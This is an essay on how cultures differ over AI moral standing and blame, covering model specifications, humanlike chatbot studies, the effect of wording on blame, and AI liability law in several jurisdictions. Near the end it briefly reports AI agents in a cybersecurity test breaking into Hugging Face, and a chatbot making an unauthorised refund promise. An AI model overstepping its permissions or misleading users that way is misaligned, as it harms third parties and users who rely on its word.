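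Relativism also fits poorly with the argument for local rules, although people often associate the two. Premise 2 is the moral claim that rules in every society must be acceptable to the people who live under them. A consistent relativist would have to say that this claim is true only where people believe it, so the argument would give nobody a reason to object in a society that thought its rulers were entitled to impose any rule they liked.

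At the other extreme, some people want one universal standard. Coeckelbergh (2025), in *Three challenges for a global AI ethics*, discusses the theologian Hans Küng, who proposed a minimal global ethic of dignity, human rights, solidarity and peace. Such a standard is less universal than it looks, because people can agree on its words and still interpret them differently. Coeckelbergh cites critics who note that people have used dignity both to defend care robots for the elderly and to oppose them. *Lost in Translation* (2026) reports interviews in which participants treated fairness, privacy and transparency as ideas whose meaning depends on local norms and living conditions.

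An intermediate position treats human rights as a minimum and lets societies differ beyond it. Wong (2020), in *Cultural Differences as Excuses?*, argues that anyone who bases AI governance on human rights has to take cultural values into account, for both philosophical and practical reasons. Ess (2020) defends a related view, ethical pluralism, on which societies can share some core values but interpret and practise them differently. Coeckelbergh is sympathetic but warns against using cultural difference as an excuse for giving up on a common ethics.

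A human rights floor would rule out a car that sacrificed homeless people, since human rights belong equally to everyone, but it would not settle whether an executive should resign over a predecessor's mistake. Canca (2019), in *AI & Global Governance*, objects that the Universal Declaration of Human Rights can't replace ethics, and cases like the executive's show why. That objection applies to using human rights to answer every ethical question. A floor can leave many questions open if societies may reasonably answer them differently.

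People everywhere still need a reason to accept the minimum standard. Rawls's answer was an overlapping consensus, in which people support the same principle for different reasons. For example, parents might all support a rule against tormenting robots in a nursery. One may think the robot can suffer, another may worry that children will learn cruelty, and a third may just want children to respect property. None has to give up a belief to support the rule.

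Gabriel applies this idea to AI and finds that human rights are a promising candidate, because thinkers have defended them from within African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions. Rights not to suffer violence have wide support but give little guidance on what AI should aim for, while rights to goods such as health care would give more guidance but have less support. Gabriel also discusses a review of 84 AI ethics documents, which found convergence on five principles, including fairness and responsibility. But the documents differed on what the principles meant, and Africa, Central Asia, and South and Central America were underrepresented. Gabriel concludes that talk of an overlapping consensus might be premature.

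*Positive Alignment* (2026) notes that some political traditions openly rank certain values below stability or obedience to institutions, so developers can't assume that everyone will come to agree. It denies that respecting different values requires relativism, but accepts that designing an AI means taking a side when values truly conflict. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) concludes that people should be able to see such conflicts instead of having a system smooth them over. A company that compromises between two countries' views of blame could at least disclose the compromise and explain it.

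Coeckelbergh is more pessimistic for political reasons. The patient dialogue that pluralists recommend needs trust between countries, and nationalism and war destroy that trust. As a fallback, Coeckelbergh suggests that states agree on a few minimal rules for AI because each would be worse off without them. Self-interest might produce rules against dangerous uses that cross borders. It seems much less likely to produce agreement on who should take the blame when a care robot drops a patient, because one country loses little if another answers that question differently.

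### Using public views as evidence

Savulescu and his co-authors offer the most detailed account of what to do with surveys. They call it collective reflective equilibrium in practice, after Rawls's method of adjusting one's principles and one's judgments about cases until they fit together. Policymakers would follow roughly these steps:

1. Collect public judgments about a technology.
2. Discard those that are unrepresentative, depend on how the question was worded, or clearly reflect prejudice.
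3. Compare what remains with the main ethical theories and principles.
4. Favour policies that fit both the public's judgments and most of the theories, and reject judgments that nearly all the theories oppose.

They apply this to the Moral Machine using three theories. Kantians hold that human dignity forbids trading some people's rights for the good of others. Utilitarians want the greatest total well-being. Contractualists ask what people would choose if they did not know which person in the accident they would be.

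| Public preference | Kantian | Utilitarian | Contractualist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save more lives | Opposed on one reading, which gives everyone an equal chance | In favour | In favour |
| Save the young before the old | Opposed | In favour | Probably in favour |
| Save women before men | Opposed | Opposed | Opposed |

Under this method, no country should program cars to save women before men, however popular the idea is there. The theories disagree about age, though, and Savulescu and colleagues admit that they have no set procedure for such cases. They suggest giving more weight to theories that better reflect the public's views, which could justify a rule favouring the young in a Southern country and a rule of strict equality in an Eastern one.

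The results depend on who chooses the theories. All three come from Western philosophy, so the original worry about whose values prevail remains. Adding Confucian ethics, with its respect for the old, might change the verdict on age. The method can include more traditions, but the more it includes, the fewer preferences will fit most of them.

Screening out prejudice is also harder for judgments about blame than for judgments about crashes. Policymakers would have to decide whether blaming a new chief executive is a prejudice or a value they should respect. An American committee and a Japanese one might decide differently, each thinking that it had only removed bias. A mixed committee that had to give its reasons in public would be more likely to notice that it was also choosing between values.

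In *Eliciting normative judgments for ethically and politically legitimate policy-making*, Tsiakiri, Yeo and Savulescu compare the method with referendums. Using health care as their example, they argue that a referendum often gives a crude result that misses people's reasons. Those reasons matter here because the same vote can rest on a fact, a value or a convention. If half of a country's people want to punish a robot, policymakers need to know whether those people think the robot suffers, want to satisfy the victims, or have confused the robot with its operator.

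In *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, Schuster and Kilov (2025) argue that where reasonable people disagree, the methods AI developers use give neither enough reason to think a model's answer is correct nor enough political legitimacy to impose it. These methods include crowdsourcing moral judgments, training a model on people's ratings of its answers, and training it to follow written principles. If Schuster and Kilov are right, local versions of these methods would not solve the problem. A model trained on Japanese ratings would reflect the raters' opinions, but nobody in Japan would have authorised the raters to decide.

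### Whether disagreement should lower confidence about moral standing

Disagreement about whether AI has moral standing is an especially difficult problem for Premise 2. If rules must be acceptable to everyone who lives under them, one must first know who counts as "everyone". *Artificial Persons* (2026) raises this problem for Rawls, whose theory is about free and equal citizens with a sense of justice and their own idea of a good life. An AI with both capacities might also have a claim to be a citizen. Asking which rules humans could accept would then leave out a citizen, so this method can't be used to decide whether the AI is one.

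People therefore have to form a view about moral standing in some other way, and learning that other cultures disagree may be a reason to be less sure of it. Suppose Maria thinks there is a 2% chance that it is possible to wrong a chatbot, then learns that people in another country typically put it at 20%. How much she should change her estimate depends on what each view is based on. If she has studied how the system works and they are basing their estimate on films, she has little reason to change hers. If they are all equally well informed and relying on gut feeling, she has no good reason to trust her own feeling more than theirs.

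In that second case, she might also reflect that if she had grown up there, she would probably feel as they do. This doesn't prove her wrong, since her belief that germs cause disease depends on her upbringing too. But there is plenty of evidence for germs that doesn't depend on where anyone grew up, and there is no such evidence behind a bare feeling that a chatbot is "just a machine" or that it must be somebody. Both she and the people in the other country should therefore become less sure.

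Maria need not adopt the world average, because survey respondents are not independent experts. Many have seen the same films and advertisements, and some of the national differences may come from translation or from how people use rating scales. Someone who calls a chatbot conscious in a survey may mean very little by it.

Agreement between cultures may be more informative than disagreement. Savulescu and colleagues note that many philosophers take an intuition more seriously if people in different cultures share it and nobody has shown it to be biased. In six very different countries, people gave more moral standing to things they thought could feel. This agreement supports the principle that feeling matters morally, although it leaves open whether any machine feels. The support is limited, because people in most societies once agreed that women should be subordinate to men.

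How Maria should act on her new uncertainty depends on the consequences of being wrong. If her confidence rose from 2% to 10%, it would still be far below what the typical American wants before giving a machine any moral consideration. The increase might justify a cheap precaution, such as storing a retired model instead of deleting it, but it would not justify giving chatbots the vote. The case for that precaution would be equally good in every country where storage costs the same.

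## What a model used worldwide should say and do about its own responsibility

Companies that offer one AI model in dozens of countries already write rules on these matters. A model specification is a developer's written statement of how its model should behave. Anthropic calls the one for its model Claude a constitution, and OpenAI calls its own the Model Spec. A specification that deals with responsibility has to settle at least five things:

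- what the model answers when somebody asks whether it is conscious or has moral standing
- how it admits and explains a mistake
- whom it names when somebody asks who is at fault for harm caused by an AI
- how humanlike it sounds
- which of these may change with the user's language or country

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have written

Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026. As Nolan reports in *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles* (2026), the company moved away from a simple list of rules and considered the idea that Claude might have "some kind of consciousness or moral status". In the constitution, Anthropic also asks Claude to own its mistakes without excessive anxiety.

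OpenAI's *Model Spec* (27 October 2025 version) tells the model not to make confident claims about its own consciousness, and counts both a flat "yes" and a flat "no" as violations. The model should not bring the subject up, and if a user presses it, it should answer that people still debate whether AI can have subjective experience. OpenAI calls this a practical choice and believes it reflects the scientific consensus. Other passages lean a little further towards "no". One describes the assistant as "fundamentally a tool", and another jokingly calls it "a matrix of numbers, after all".

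OpenAI says that if the model makes a significant error, or does something with side effects the user might not expect, the model should try to acknowledge this immediately and then correct course or ask for guidance. It should apologise only once in a given context, because OpenAI thinks repeated apologies waste people's time and can seem condescending.

When a user asks who is at fault, two of OpenAI's broader instructions apply. On moral questions, the model should generally describe the relevant laws, norms and cultural perspectives without taking a side, but it should answer plainly where there is no real ambiguity. It must also be willing to criticise OpenAI, and one of the company's examples treats it as a violation if the model refuses to do so because OpenAI created it. A model that named everyone involved in an accident except its own developer would break the spirit of that example.

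OpenAI allows its models to use a humanlike tone but not to pretend to have feelings. If a sad user asks how the model is doing, it can say "chugging along as always", but it should not claim to be sad too or stiffly remind the user that it has no feelings.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe two later updates. The December 2025 update mostly concerned teenagers, and the August 2026 update added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits. Neither note mentions a change to the passage on consciousness. OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully behave as the document describes, so a written rule is only partial evidence of what users get.

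### What may change from country to country

OpenAI gives each instruction a level of authority. Nobody can override a root-level rule in a conversation, but the model can set a guideline aside even if the context only hints that it should. OpenAI promises that localisation in ChatGPT and its other consumer products will not override anything above the guideline level, except to comply with the law. The table shows how that promise applies to the instructions that matter most for responsibility.

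| Instruction | Level | Open to localisation? |
|---|---|---|
| Do not encourage isolation or emotional reliance on the model | Root | No |
| Do not mislead the user | User | No |
| Acknowledge a significant error | User | No |
| Do not pretend to be human or to have feelings | User | No |
| Make no confident claims about your own consciousness | Guideline | Yes |
| Apologise only once | Guideline | Yes |
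| Be warm, and suitably professional | Guideline | Yes |

Most of this is sensible. A company can apologise twice where customers expect it, but it can't hide the error. Surprisingly, the answer about consciousness is in the same category as warmth. Read literally, the promise would let OpenAI have ChatGPT deny being conscious in Cairo and express doubt in Madrid. OpenAI probably did not intend this, since one reason it gives for its default answer is that researchers can easily remove that answer. The rule against misleading users should also prevent the worst cases, because the same evidence can't justify confidence in one city and doubt in another. A developer that wants one factual answer everywhere could simply place that answer at a higher level.

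OpenAI's own examples already include an answer that changes with the language of the question. When an American asks in English whether all lives matter, the model says yes and adds that people have used the phrase to reject the Black Lives Matter movement. When somebody asks in Korean, it only says yes. The added context would help the American but puzzle the person asking in Korean, and neither answer is false.

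The exception for legal compliance could be large. In December 2025 China's internet regulator published draft rules that would require providers of humanlike AI services to make clear to users that they are dealing with an AI, and to remind them after two hours of continuous use. A developer could follow such a rule in one country without contradicting what it tells people elsewhere, because the rule adds a true statement. A law that required a model to deny making mistakes would create a contradiction, because the denial would be false. OpenAI promises to be open about significant changes it makes because of local laws, especially where they might affect fundamental human rights.

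OpenAI encourages businesses that build products on its models to keep the same limits on localisation, but does not require it. A travel company could give its booking assistant a personality and a policy on apologies that ChatGPT would not have, and its customers might never learn who made those choices.

### Asking the public

Both companies have asked outsiders what the rules should be. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Liao, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) starts from the view that developers should not be the only people who decide how a language model behaves. It describes a process for choosing whose views to collect, gathering principles from those people, training a model on them and evaluating the result. Anthropic tried this process with about 1,000 Americans, so it is a useful precedent for gathering public input but not for dealing with differences between countries.

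For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide and compared their views with its Model Spec. Respondents largely agreed with the Spec, and OpenAI adopted some changes where they did not. The September 2025 update included several of these changes.

Broad agreement is encouraging, but the method made it easier to find. OpenAI built the test questions from scenarios that covered principles already in the Spec, so people could object to what OpenAI had written on a subject but had less chance to point out a subject it had missed. In data that OpenAI released later, participants rated six criteria for a good answer from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this) and could also write their own. But nobody else saw or rated these added criteria, so the data cannot show whether an idea from one person in Mexico had wide support there.

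The sample is also small for comparing countries. If OpenAI had divided 1,000 people equally among 20 countries, each would have had 50. That is roughly the size of the groups in the war-crime experiment, which could easily have missed a modest difference. Overall agreement can also hide a local objection, since the worldwide figure would fall by only five percentage points if all 50 people in one country disagreed.

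In a survey on responsibility, researchers would show people in each country several replies to the same mistake and ask which they would accept, as well as which they like best. As the delivery-robot example suggested, people with different favourites may still accept the same reply.

### How humanlike the model should seem

The best evidence on this choice comes from the second study by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, which varied the chatbot's design and measured the effects. It included 400 people each in the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil. All of them knew they were talking to an AI.

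The researchers independently varied the chatbot's appearance and style, and how sociable it was. The humanlike version had a local first name and a human emoji, wrote casually, and varied the length and speed of its replies. The other version had a robot emoji and answered quickly in a neutral style. Each version either kept to facts and the task or showed warmth, asked friendly follow-up questions and adapted to the user's personality. The table shows how much each combination raised the "humanlike" rating, on a scale from 1 to 5, above that of the plainest version.

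| | Factual conversation | Sociable conversation |
|---|---|---|
| **Machinelike appearance and style** | baseline | +0.18 |
| **Humanlike appearance and style** | +0.20 | +0.39 |

The two effects are additive, so a developer who wants a less humanlike model could get about half the reduction by dropping only the name and the artificial delays, or only the warmth.

The researchers measured trust with a variant of the Trust game. Participants could send the chatbot any part of 100 points, which were worth real money. The chatbot received three times what they sent and decided how much to return. Somebody who sent 40 points kept 60, and the chatbot had 120 to share or keep. Participants sent almost exactly the same amount to the most and least humanlike versions (a difference of 0.002 standard deviations), but they wrote more messages to the most humanlike one (by 0.25 standard deviations).

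This is good evidence that a human name and a friendly manner don't automatically make people trust a machine with money. But the finding is narrow, because participants had been chatting about subjects like food, and the researchers told them that the AI's goal was to maximise its own points. Many people would also hesitate to trust a friendly human with money if they were told that person had the same goal.

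The results differed between countries:

- **Brazil.** Humanlike design made people keener to use the chatbot again, more engaged, more likely to see it as a potential friend, and more trusting by their own account.
- **Japan.** The version with a humanlike appearance but a factual manner had the opposite effect on trust, friendship and willingness to use it again.
- **Germany and the United States.** The most humanlike version did seem significantly more human to participants, as it did in Brazil.
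- **Egypt and India.** It did not seem significantly more human, and the same was true in Japan.

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues conclude that developers should abandon one-size-fits-all design, but they base this strong recommendation on country results that they call exploratory. Only about 100 people in each country tried each version, so the study could reliably detect only country-level effects of at least 0.40 standard deviations, which is larger than the worldwide effect on engagement. The researchers compared three designs with the baseline on six outcomes in six countries, making 108 comparisons. About five of those would look significant by chance even if the designs had no effect. The Brazilian results are more convincing than a single significant comparison because several measures moved in the same direction, but one study is weak evidence for creating a Brazilian version of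 a chatbot.

The study also included no questions about blame, so it can't show whether a user in São Paulo who sees the chatbot as a friend would forgive it more easily, blame it more, or stop thinking about the company behind it.

In the team's ten-country study, 76% of participants said they would prefer a more humanlike AI than the one they had just used. A company could also profit from the Brazilian results by using them to keep Brazilians talking to its model. OpenAI's root-level rule on emotional reliance helps because companies cannot remove it when they localise a model. A company may make its model friendlier where people like that, but it may not have the model tell a lonely user that their bond is special.

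### Whether wording moves blame

A model that has made a mistake can write "I chose the wrong date" or "the wrong date was selected". Critics of humanlike language worry that the first wording shifts blame from the maker to the machine.

*Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (Petersen and Almor, 2025) reports an experiment with 122 American students on agentive wording, which presents something as the one who acts. The students read a story in which a chatbot called Dr. A.I. recommends a dangerous home cure for a cold, several people end up in hospital and one dies. Some read that Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended" the cure, while others read that a recommendation "was generated by" Dr. A.I. They then rated how responsible the AI, the company and the patients were on a scale from 1 to 100.

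| Average responsibility | AI as the one who acts | AI as an instrument |
|---|---|---|
| Company | 72.1 | 69.3 |
| AI | 49.9 | 49.1 |
| Patients | 42.8 | 42.1 |

On average, the wording made almost no difference. But Petersen and Almor point out that averages summarize these ratings poorly because the ratings clustered at particular values. The most common ratings for the AI were 0, 50 and 100, in that order, as one would expect if people disagree about whether a machine can be responsible at all. Using a statistical model suited to such data, they found that the effect of wording depended on students' experience with AI. Students who had used AI little held it more responsible when the story presented it as acting (p = 0.032), while more experienced students did not.

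The same method suggested that agentive wording reduced the company's responsibility, but the averages went slightly the other way. When a statistical model lets the effect of wording depend on experience, its main figure for wording describes people at one level of experience, not the whole group. Some students may also have reacted to differences in content rather than grammar, since only the agentive version called the recommendation an error and only the instrument version mentioned that the chatbot relied on the company's data.

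Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with 815 people in the United States for *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* Most of them read seven or eight pages of ordinary articles about either language models or recommendation systems, in a humanlike or a plain version. For example, the humanlike version described how models "think and make the decisions they do", while the plain version referred to "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI by responsibility for various harms, such as a customer arriving at a closed restaurant because its chatbot gave the wrong opening hours.

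Across both technologies, the evidence suggested that wording had little or no effect on how people ranked the developer, the user or the AI. For articles about language models alone, it suggested no effect on the developer's rank but was inconclusive about the user's and the AI's.

Hou and colleagues also gave 97 people articles about catastrophic risks from AI, to check that reading could change minds within one session. People became much more negative about AI's effect on society, but even these articles did not noticeably change how they ranked users and developers. The check therefore shows that the method can detect shifts in general opinion, but not whether it can detect shifts in blame. Rankings can also miss large changes in opinion, because someone who comes to think the AI is far more responsible than before, but still less so than the developer, gives the same ranking both times.

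The two studies are compatible. Petersen and Almor changed the account of the accident, while Hou and colleagues changed background reading about the technology, so any effect should be easier to find in Petersen and Almor's study. Both studied only Americans, and neither tested a chatbot's own apology. On this evidence, a developer has little reason to worry about a chatbot using the word "I", though it might take more care with people who are new to AI.

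There is still good reason to prefer "I chose the wrong date", which is clearer and implies only causal responsibility, something a machine can have under any theory. "I take full responsibility" implies much more. If most philosophers are right, the model can't bear moral responsibility, and it certainly can't pay for a new ticket. A user who reads "I take full responsibility" may think the matter is settled and never write to the company. So the model can say what it did in the first person, as long as it also names the business that has to put things right.

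### Whether a model answers alike in every language

A specification written in English does not guarantee the same behaviour in Hausa or Japanese. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues wrote their chatbot's instructions in English, even when it spoke to participants in Arabic or Hindi. Testers from each country tried the chatbot beforehand, but an instruction to be "warm" could still produce more warmth in Portuguese than in Japanese. Some of the apparent differences between users might therefore come from the chatbot behaving differently in each language.

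Models also learn from text written in each language, and that text may treat blame differently. Japanese newspapers, for instance, focused more on the company in corporate scandals than American ones did. A model asked in Japanese about an accident might well do the same. There seems to be little published evidence on whether this happens, or on whether models describe their own minds differently across languages.

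A developer could cheaply test whether a model's claims about its own consciousness vary by language. It could ask "Are you conscious?" and several similar questions hundreds of times in each language, and have bilingual raters sort the answers into confident denials, confident claims and expressions of doubt. Suppose that 5% of 400 English answers and 15% of 400 Japanese answers were confident denials. That gap of ten percentage points would have a margin of error of about four points, so it would be unlikely to be due to chance. The raters would also need to check that the questions meant the same thing in each language.

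To test how the model assigns blame, the developer could describe the same accident in every language and ask the model to rate how much blame the user, the AI, the company that deployed it and the company that built it each deserve. The developer could also change the stated location separately from the language, so that some Japanese questions come from users in Chicago. That would show whether the model responds to the language or to an assumption about the country. Replacing the name of the AI's maker with a competitor's would show whether the model assigns less blame to its own developer.

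### One answer, local answers or a mixture

The simplest policy is to give everyone the same answer in the same manner. The best argument for it is that many of the questions are about facts, which do not change with the user's location. A single answer is also easier for outsiders to check. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* argues that people need to understand how and why AI treats them as it does, and this is harder if the treatment depends on where they live. The drawback is that no manner is neutral, so a developer that never adapts in effect exports its own habits. A casual "Sorry about that!" may be normal in California but sound careless in a formal letter of apology elsewhere.

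At the other extreme, a developer could adapt everything to local views, including what the model claims about itself and whom it blames. The best argument for this is that local people could choose their own answers instead of accepting a foreign company's. Users might also find such a model easier to deal with, as some Brazilians seemed to find the humanlike chatbot.

A model that fully adapted to local beliefs would tell people what they already believe, whatever the evidence. It might assure users in Arabic-speaking regions that it has no mind while hinting to users in Southern Europe that it might. Adapting to local views about blame is even riskier. If surveys found that people in one country tend to blame themselves for failures, a company could have its model encourage this, and would save money by doing so.

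The mixed policy seems the best of the three. Under it, the model makes the same factual claims everywhere but varies its manner. The policy follows from the distinction between facts, values and conventions. Where people hold different values, as they do about whether a new chief executive should answer for a predecessor's mistake, the model can describe the disagreement instead of giving each user the locally accepted answer. The policy's weakness is that manner can imply factual claims. An apology can sound like an admission of fault, and a human first name or a pause for "typing" may suggest that the user is talking to a person.

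A developer can test whether the Japanese and American replies differ only in manner. It could translate the Japanese reply into English and the American reply into Japanese, show each reader one of the two replies, and ask what went wrong, who or what made the mistake, and whom they would ask for a refund. If the answers depend on which reply people read, the replies differ in more than manner, and the developer should rewrite at least one reply.

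### A wrong flight in Tokyo, Lagos and Chicago

Suppose three people use the same travel company's AI agent. Each asks for a flight on Friday, and the agent books Saturday instead. Their requests were clear, and the airline's website showed the right dates. Changing each ticket costs $90 today and $200 from tomorrow.

All three users need the same information as soon as the agent notices:

1. It booked Saturday although the user asked for Friday.
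2. The user's request was clear.
3. A change costs $90 today and more tomorrow, and there are seats left on Friday.
4. The travel company runs the service and handles claims for the cost, and a person there can review the case.

The agent should then ask whether to make the change, because spending another $90 without permission would risk a second mistake. It should not invent a reason for the error. It can check its records to see that it selected Saturday, but it may have no reliable way of knowing why, so "I was confused by the calendar" would be a guess presented as an explanation.

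The manner could start out as follows.

| User | Opening | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Tokyo, writing in Japanese | A formal apology, then the facts, with an early offer to involve a member of staff | Formal Japanese customer service, and the evidence that Japanese students look to an organisation's leaders |
| Lagos, writing in English | A courteous apology in the default professional tone, then the facts | No good evidence for anything more specific |
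| Chicago, writing in English | A brief "sorry", then the facts and the choice | American habits of informal service |

None of these openings is based on an experiment with AI apologies, so the company should test them on customers. The entry for Lagos is deliberately plain. Nigerians in the ten-country study found the chatbot more humanlike than Americans did, but that doesn't show how they want it to apologise, and an invented "Nigerian style" would be worse than none. The user's language and tone are also better guides than location. For example, a Nigerian engineer in Tokyo who writes two brisk lines in English probably wants an equally brisk reply in English.

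If a user then asks whose fault it was, the agent can repeat that it selected the wrong day and that the user did not cause the mistake. It can add that the travel company chose to offer the service, and that the agent doesn't know whether the fault lay in the model, which another company built, or in how the travel company set the model up. The answer should be the same in all three cities, even if people in one of them would be quicker to blame the machine.

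If a user asks whether the agent feels bad, it should answer that it doesn't know, and that people still debate whether an AI can feel anything. The Japanese reply can be more formal, but it should not claim that the agent feels more remorse.

The pressure to please is greatest when a user asks for the $90 back. The agent should pass on the claim and explain how the company will decide it, but should promise a refund only if the company has authorised one. The system that Liang sued over in Hangzhou had made an unauthorised promise of this kind, and Air Canada had to pay for its chatbot's error.

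Suppose that, before paying, each user had also approved a summary that showed Saturday. The agent may mention this, since it is true and the company will probably consider it, but it should mention it to all three users or to none. If it raised the point only in Tokyo, because the company had learned that customers there complain less when they feel partly to blame, it would be changing what it tells users and not only how it says it.

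## Liability law where public blame and legal duty come apart

When a travel company's AI agent books the wrong flight, the agent can tell the customer who handles claims, but liability law determines whether the company has to pay. A court can make a company pay for harm that most people blame on its machine or on nobody. It can also deny a victim compensation even when everyone agrees that the company behaved badly.

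### Four ways to compensate one injury

Suppose a courier company's delivery robot swerves on a pavement in Berlin and knocks over a pedestrian called Lena. She breaks her wrist, and her lost wages and other costs come to €10,000. Another company built the robot and its software, and an employee of the courier company watches several robots at once by video.

Under fault liability, Lena has to show that somebody failed to take reasonable care and that this caused her injury. The courier company might have ignored reports of dirty sensors, for example. If everyone was careful, she bears the loss herself.

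Under strict liability, an injured person doesn't have to prove carelessness. A country could make anyone who runs robots on public pavements pay for the injuries the robots cause, as some countries do with dog owners. Modern product liability is usually strict liability for defects. The maker pays if the robot was unsafe in a way it shouldn't have been, however careful the maker was, but Lena still has to show that the robot was defective.

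Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for an employee's wrongdoing at work. If the employee was watching football instead of the robots, the courier company has to pay even if it chose and trained its staff well.

| Rule | What Lena has to show | Who pays | If everyone was careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | Carelessness that caused the injury | Whoever was careless | She gets nothing |
| Strict liability for running robots | That the robot caused the injury | The courier company | She gets paid |
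| Product liability | A defect that caused the injury | The maker | She gets paid only if the robot was defective |
| Vicarious liability | An employee's wrongdoing at work | The employer | She gets nothing |

None of these rules requires anyone to blame the robot, though courts may still compare it with a human. *ＡＩ利活用における民事責任の解釈適用に関する手引き* (2026), a guide from Japan's economy ministry (METI), compares a warehouse robot with a human forklift driver. In one example, a worker walks slowly into the robot's path and a software bug disables its safety stop. A human driver would probably have seen the worker and braked, which counts towards finding the robot defective. In another, the worker moves in front of the robot so suddenly that its safety stop works but comes too late. A human driver would probably have hit the worker too, so the robot is probably not defective. A judge can compare how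 safely the robot and a human perform without deciding whether the robot chose anything.

Vicarious liability is the hardest of the four to extend to machines, since it normally requires an employee who did something wrong. Some lawyers would treat an AI as an employee. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* describes a Pennsylvania case in which a jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer, and the court held the employer liable for the combined 64%. Courts could likewise add an AI's share of the fault to that of the company that deployed it.

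### Whether the machine itself could owe the money

A company has no mind apart from the people in it, but it has legal personhood, the capacity to hold rights and duties in its own name. It can therefore own property, sign contracts and owe damages. A legislature could give an AI the same capacity without deciding whether it is conscious. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic person" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, so that the robots could be responsible for repairing damage they caused.

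If the robot were a legal person, Lena could sue it without having to work out whether the maker, the courier company or its employee was at fault. But a robot has no money unless somebody gives it some. If the law made it solely responsible and its owner gave it €500, Lena would win her case but go uncompensated for €9,500 of her loss. Compulsory insurance would solve that problem, but a legislature can require the courier company to buy insurance without making the robot a person.

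Several US states have ruled out legal personhood for AI. Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies personhood to AI, animals, and parts of the environment. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023, and in 2024 Utah barred government bodies from granting AI personhood. These laws keep a company from presenting its AI as the proper defendant, but Lena would still need one of the four rules above to hold the company liable.

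### What the law requires now

The European Union has gone furthest in applying strict liability to AI. Its new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), counts software as a product. Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products placed on the EU market from that date. The original wording would have left products placed on the market that day under neither the old rules nor the new ones, but the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) closed the gap.

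Under the Directive, an injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the company was careless. If technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult, the person only has to show that a defect or causal link is likely. The court must then presume it exists unless the company rebuts the presumption. Courts can also order companies to disclose evidence. A maker remains liable for defects introduced by its own updates, and if it is based outside the EU, the importer or the maker's authorised representative can be liable too.

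The Directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. It doesn't cover someone whose only loss is money because of bad advice, so it would not have helped Moffatt with the airline tickets.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused an AI's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, and it later did. Fault-based claims therefore still depend on each member state's law.

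California kept its existing liability rules but removed one defence. *Civil Code section 1714.46* (AB 316) bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup*. Defendants may still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that the AI did not cause it, or that someone else was at fault.

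The exception for foreseeability is important because the argument for a responsibility gap depends on learning systems being unpredictable. A company can no longer defend itself in a California court by saying that its robot acted on its own, but it can still present evidence that nobody could have foreseen what the robot would do.

Foreseeability is already in dispute in a case about AI agents. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 after agents in one of the company's cybersecurity tests broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state alleges that the break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times.

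In China, someone harmed by AI must generally prove that a person or organisation was at fault, unless existing law provides otherwise. The Supreme People's Court set out this rule in opinions issued on 7 September 2026, which Zhao describes in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*. The opinions are not legislation, but they guide courts throughout the country. Under the opinions, judges should consider how autonomous and transparent the system was, what precautions the parties took, and how far they could foresee and control the risk. The opinions do not treat AI itself as a responsible party.

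The court said it wanted to avoid discouraging innovation while the industry is young. Wu's *Fault-Based Liability for Artificial Intelligence Torts* defends the same rule on different grounds, arguing that labelling an activity "high-risk" is not enough to justify strict liability. An injured pedestrian might object that a fault rule makes the victim pay for an accident when nobody was careless.

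Japan also relies on existing law, and METI's guide explains how courts might apply it. Japanese product liability covers only movable things, so a maker can be strictly liable for software inside a robot but not for a stand-alone app. Where AI only assists a person, the guide focuses mainly on whether that person used reasonable judgment. It cites a 2018 ruling about a driver who followed a car navigation system down a narrow road and scratched the car on overhanging trees. The court rejected the claim against the makers because drivers must judge the road for themselves.

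Where AI replaces a person's judgment, the guide's test is instead whether the business set up and ran the whole system with care. This test comes from rulings on cash machines that paid out to people using other customers' cards or passbooks.

South Korea is still deciding who should be responsible for driverless vehicles. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) explain in *Product Liability and Safety 2025* that an amendment that took effect in March 2025 set up certification and permits for vehicles that drive themselves under specified conditions. Asia Business Daily's *Collaboration Accelerates, Drawing on the UK's Institutional Experience* reports on an April 2026 forum on how to divide responsibility among manufacturers, software companies and service operators. Participants considered a licensed "driving service provider", modelled on the operator that British law created in 2024 for vehicles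 with no user in charge.

The table compares claims that do not rely on a contract, for three kinds of harm.

| | A robot's defective software injures a pedestrian | A health app's bad advice injures its user | A chatbot's wrong answer only costs money |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | No need to prove fault | Probably no need to prove fault | Depends on national law |
| California | No need to prove fault | Unsettled | Usually must prove fault |
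| China | No need to prove fault | Must prove fault | Must prove fault |
| Japan | No need to prove fault | Must prove fault | Must prove fault |
| South Korea | No need to prove fault | Probably must prove fault | Must prove fault |

The EU entry for the health app is "probably" because EU law does not treat mere information as a product, and a company might argue that its app only provided information. Otherwise, the biggest differences are in the middle column and mostly come from whether the law counts software as a product. They do not match the differences in public judgment. The EU's 1985 directive defined products as movable things, much as Japanese law does now. The EU did not need Europeans to blame machines more before it could change that definition.

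### Two rulings on what a chatbot said

Moffatt won and Liang, the user in Hangzhou, lost, but both decisions depended on fault. The different outcomes therefore do not show that Canada and China take opposite views of chatbots.

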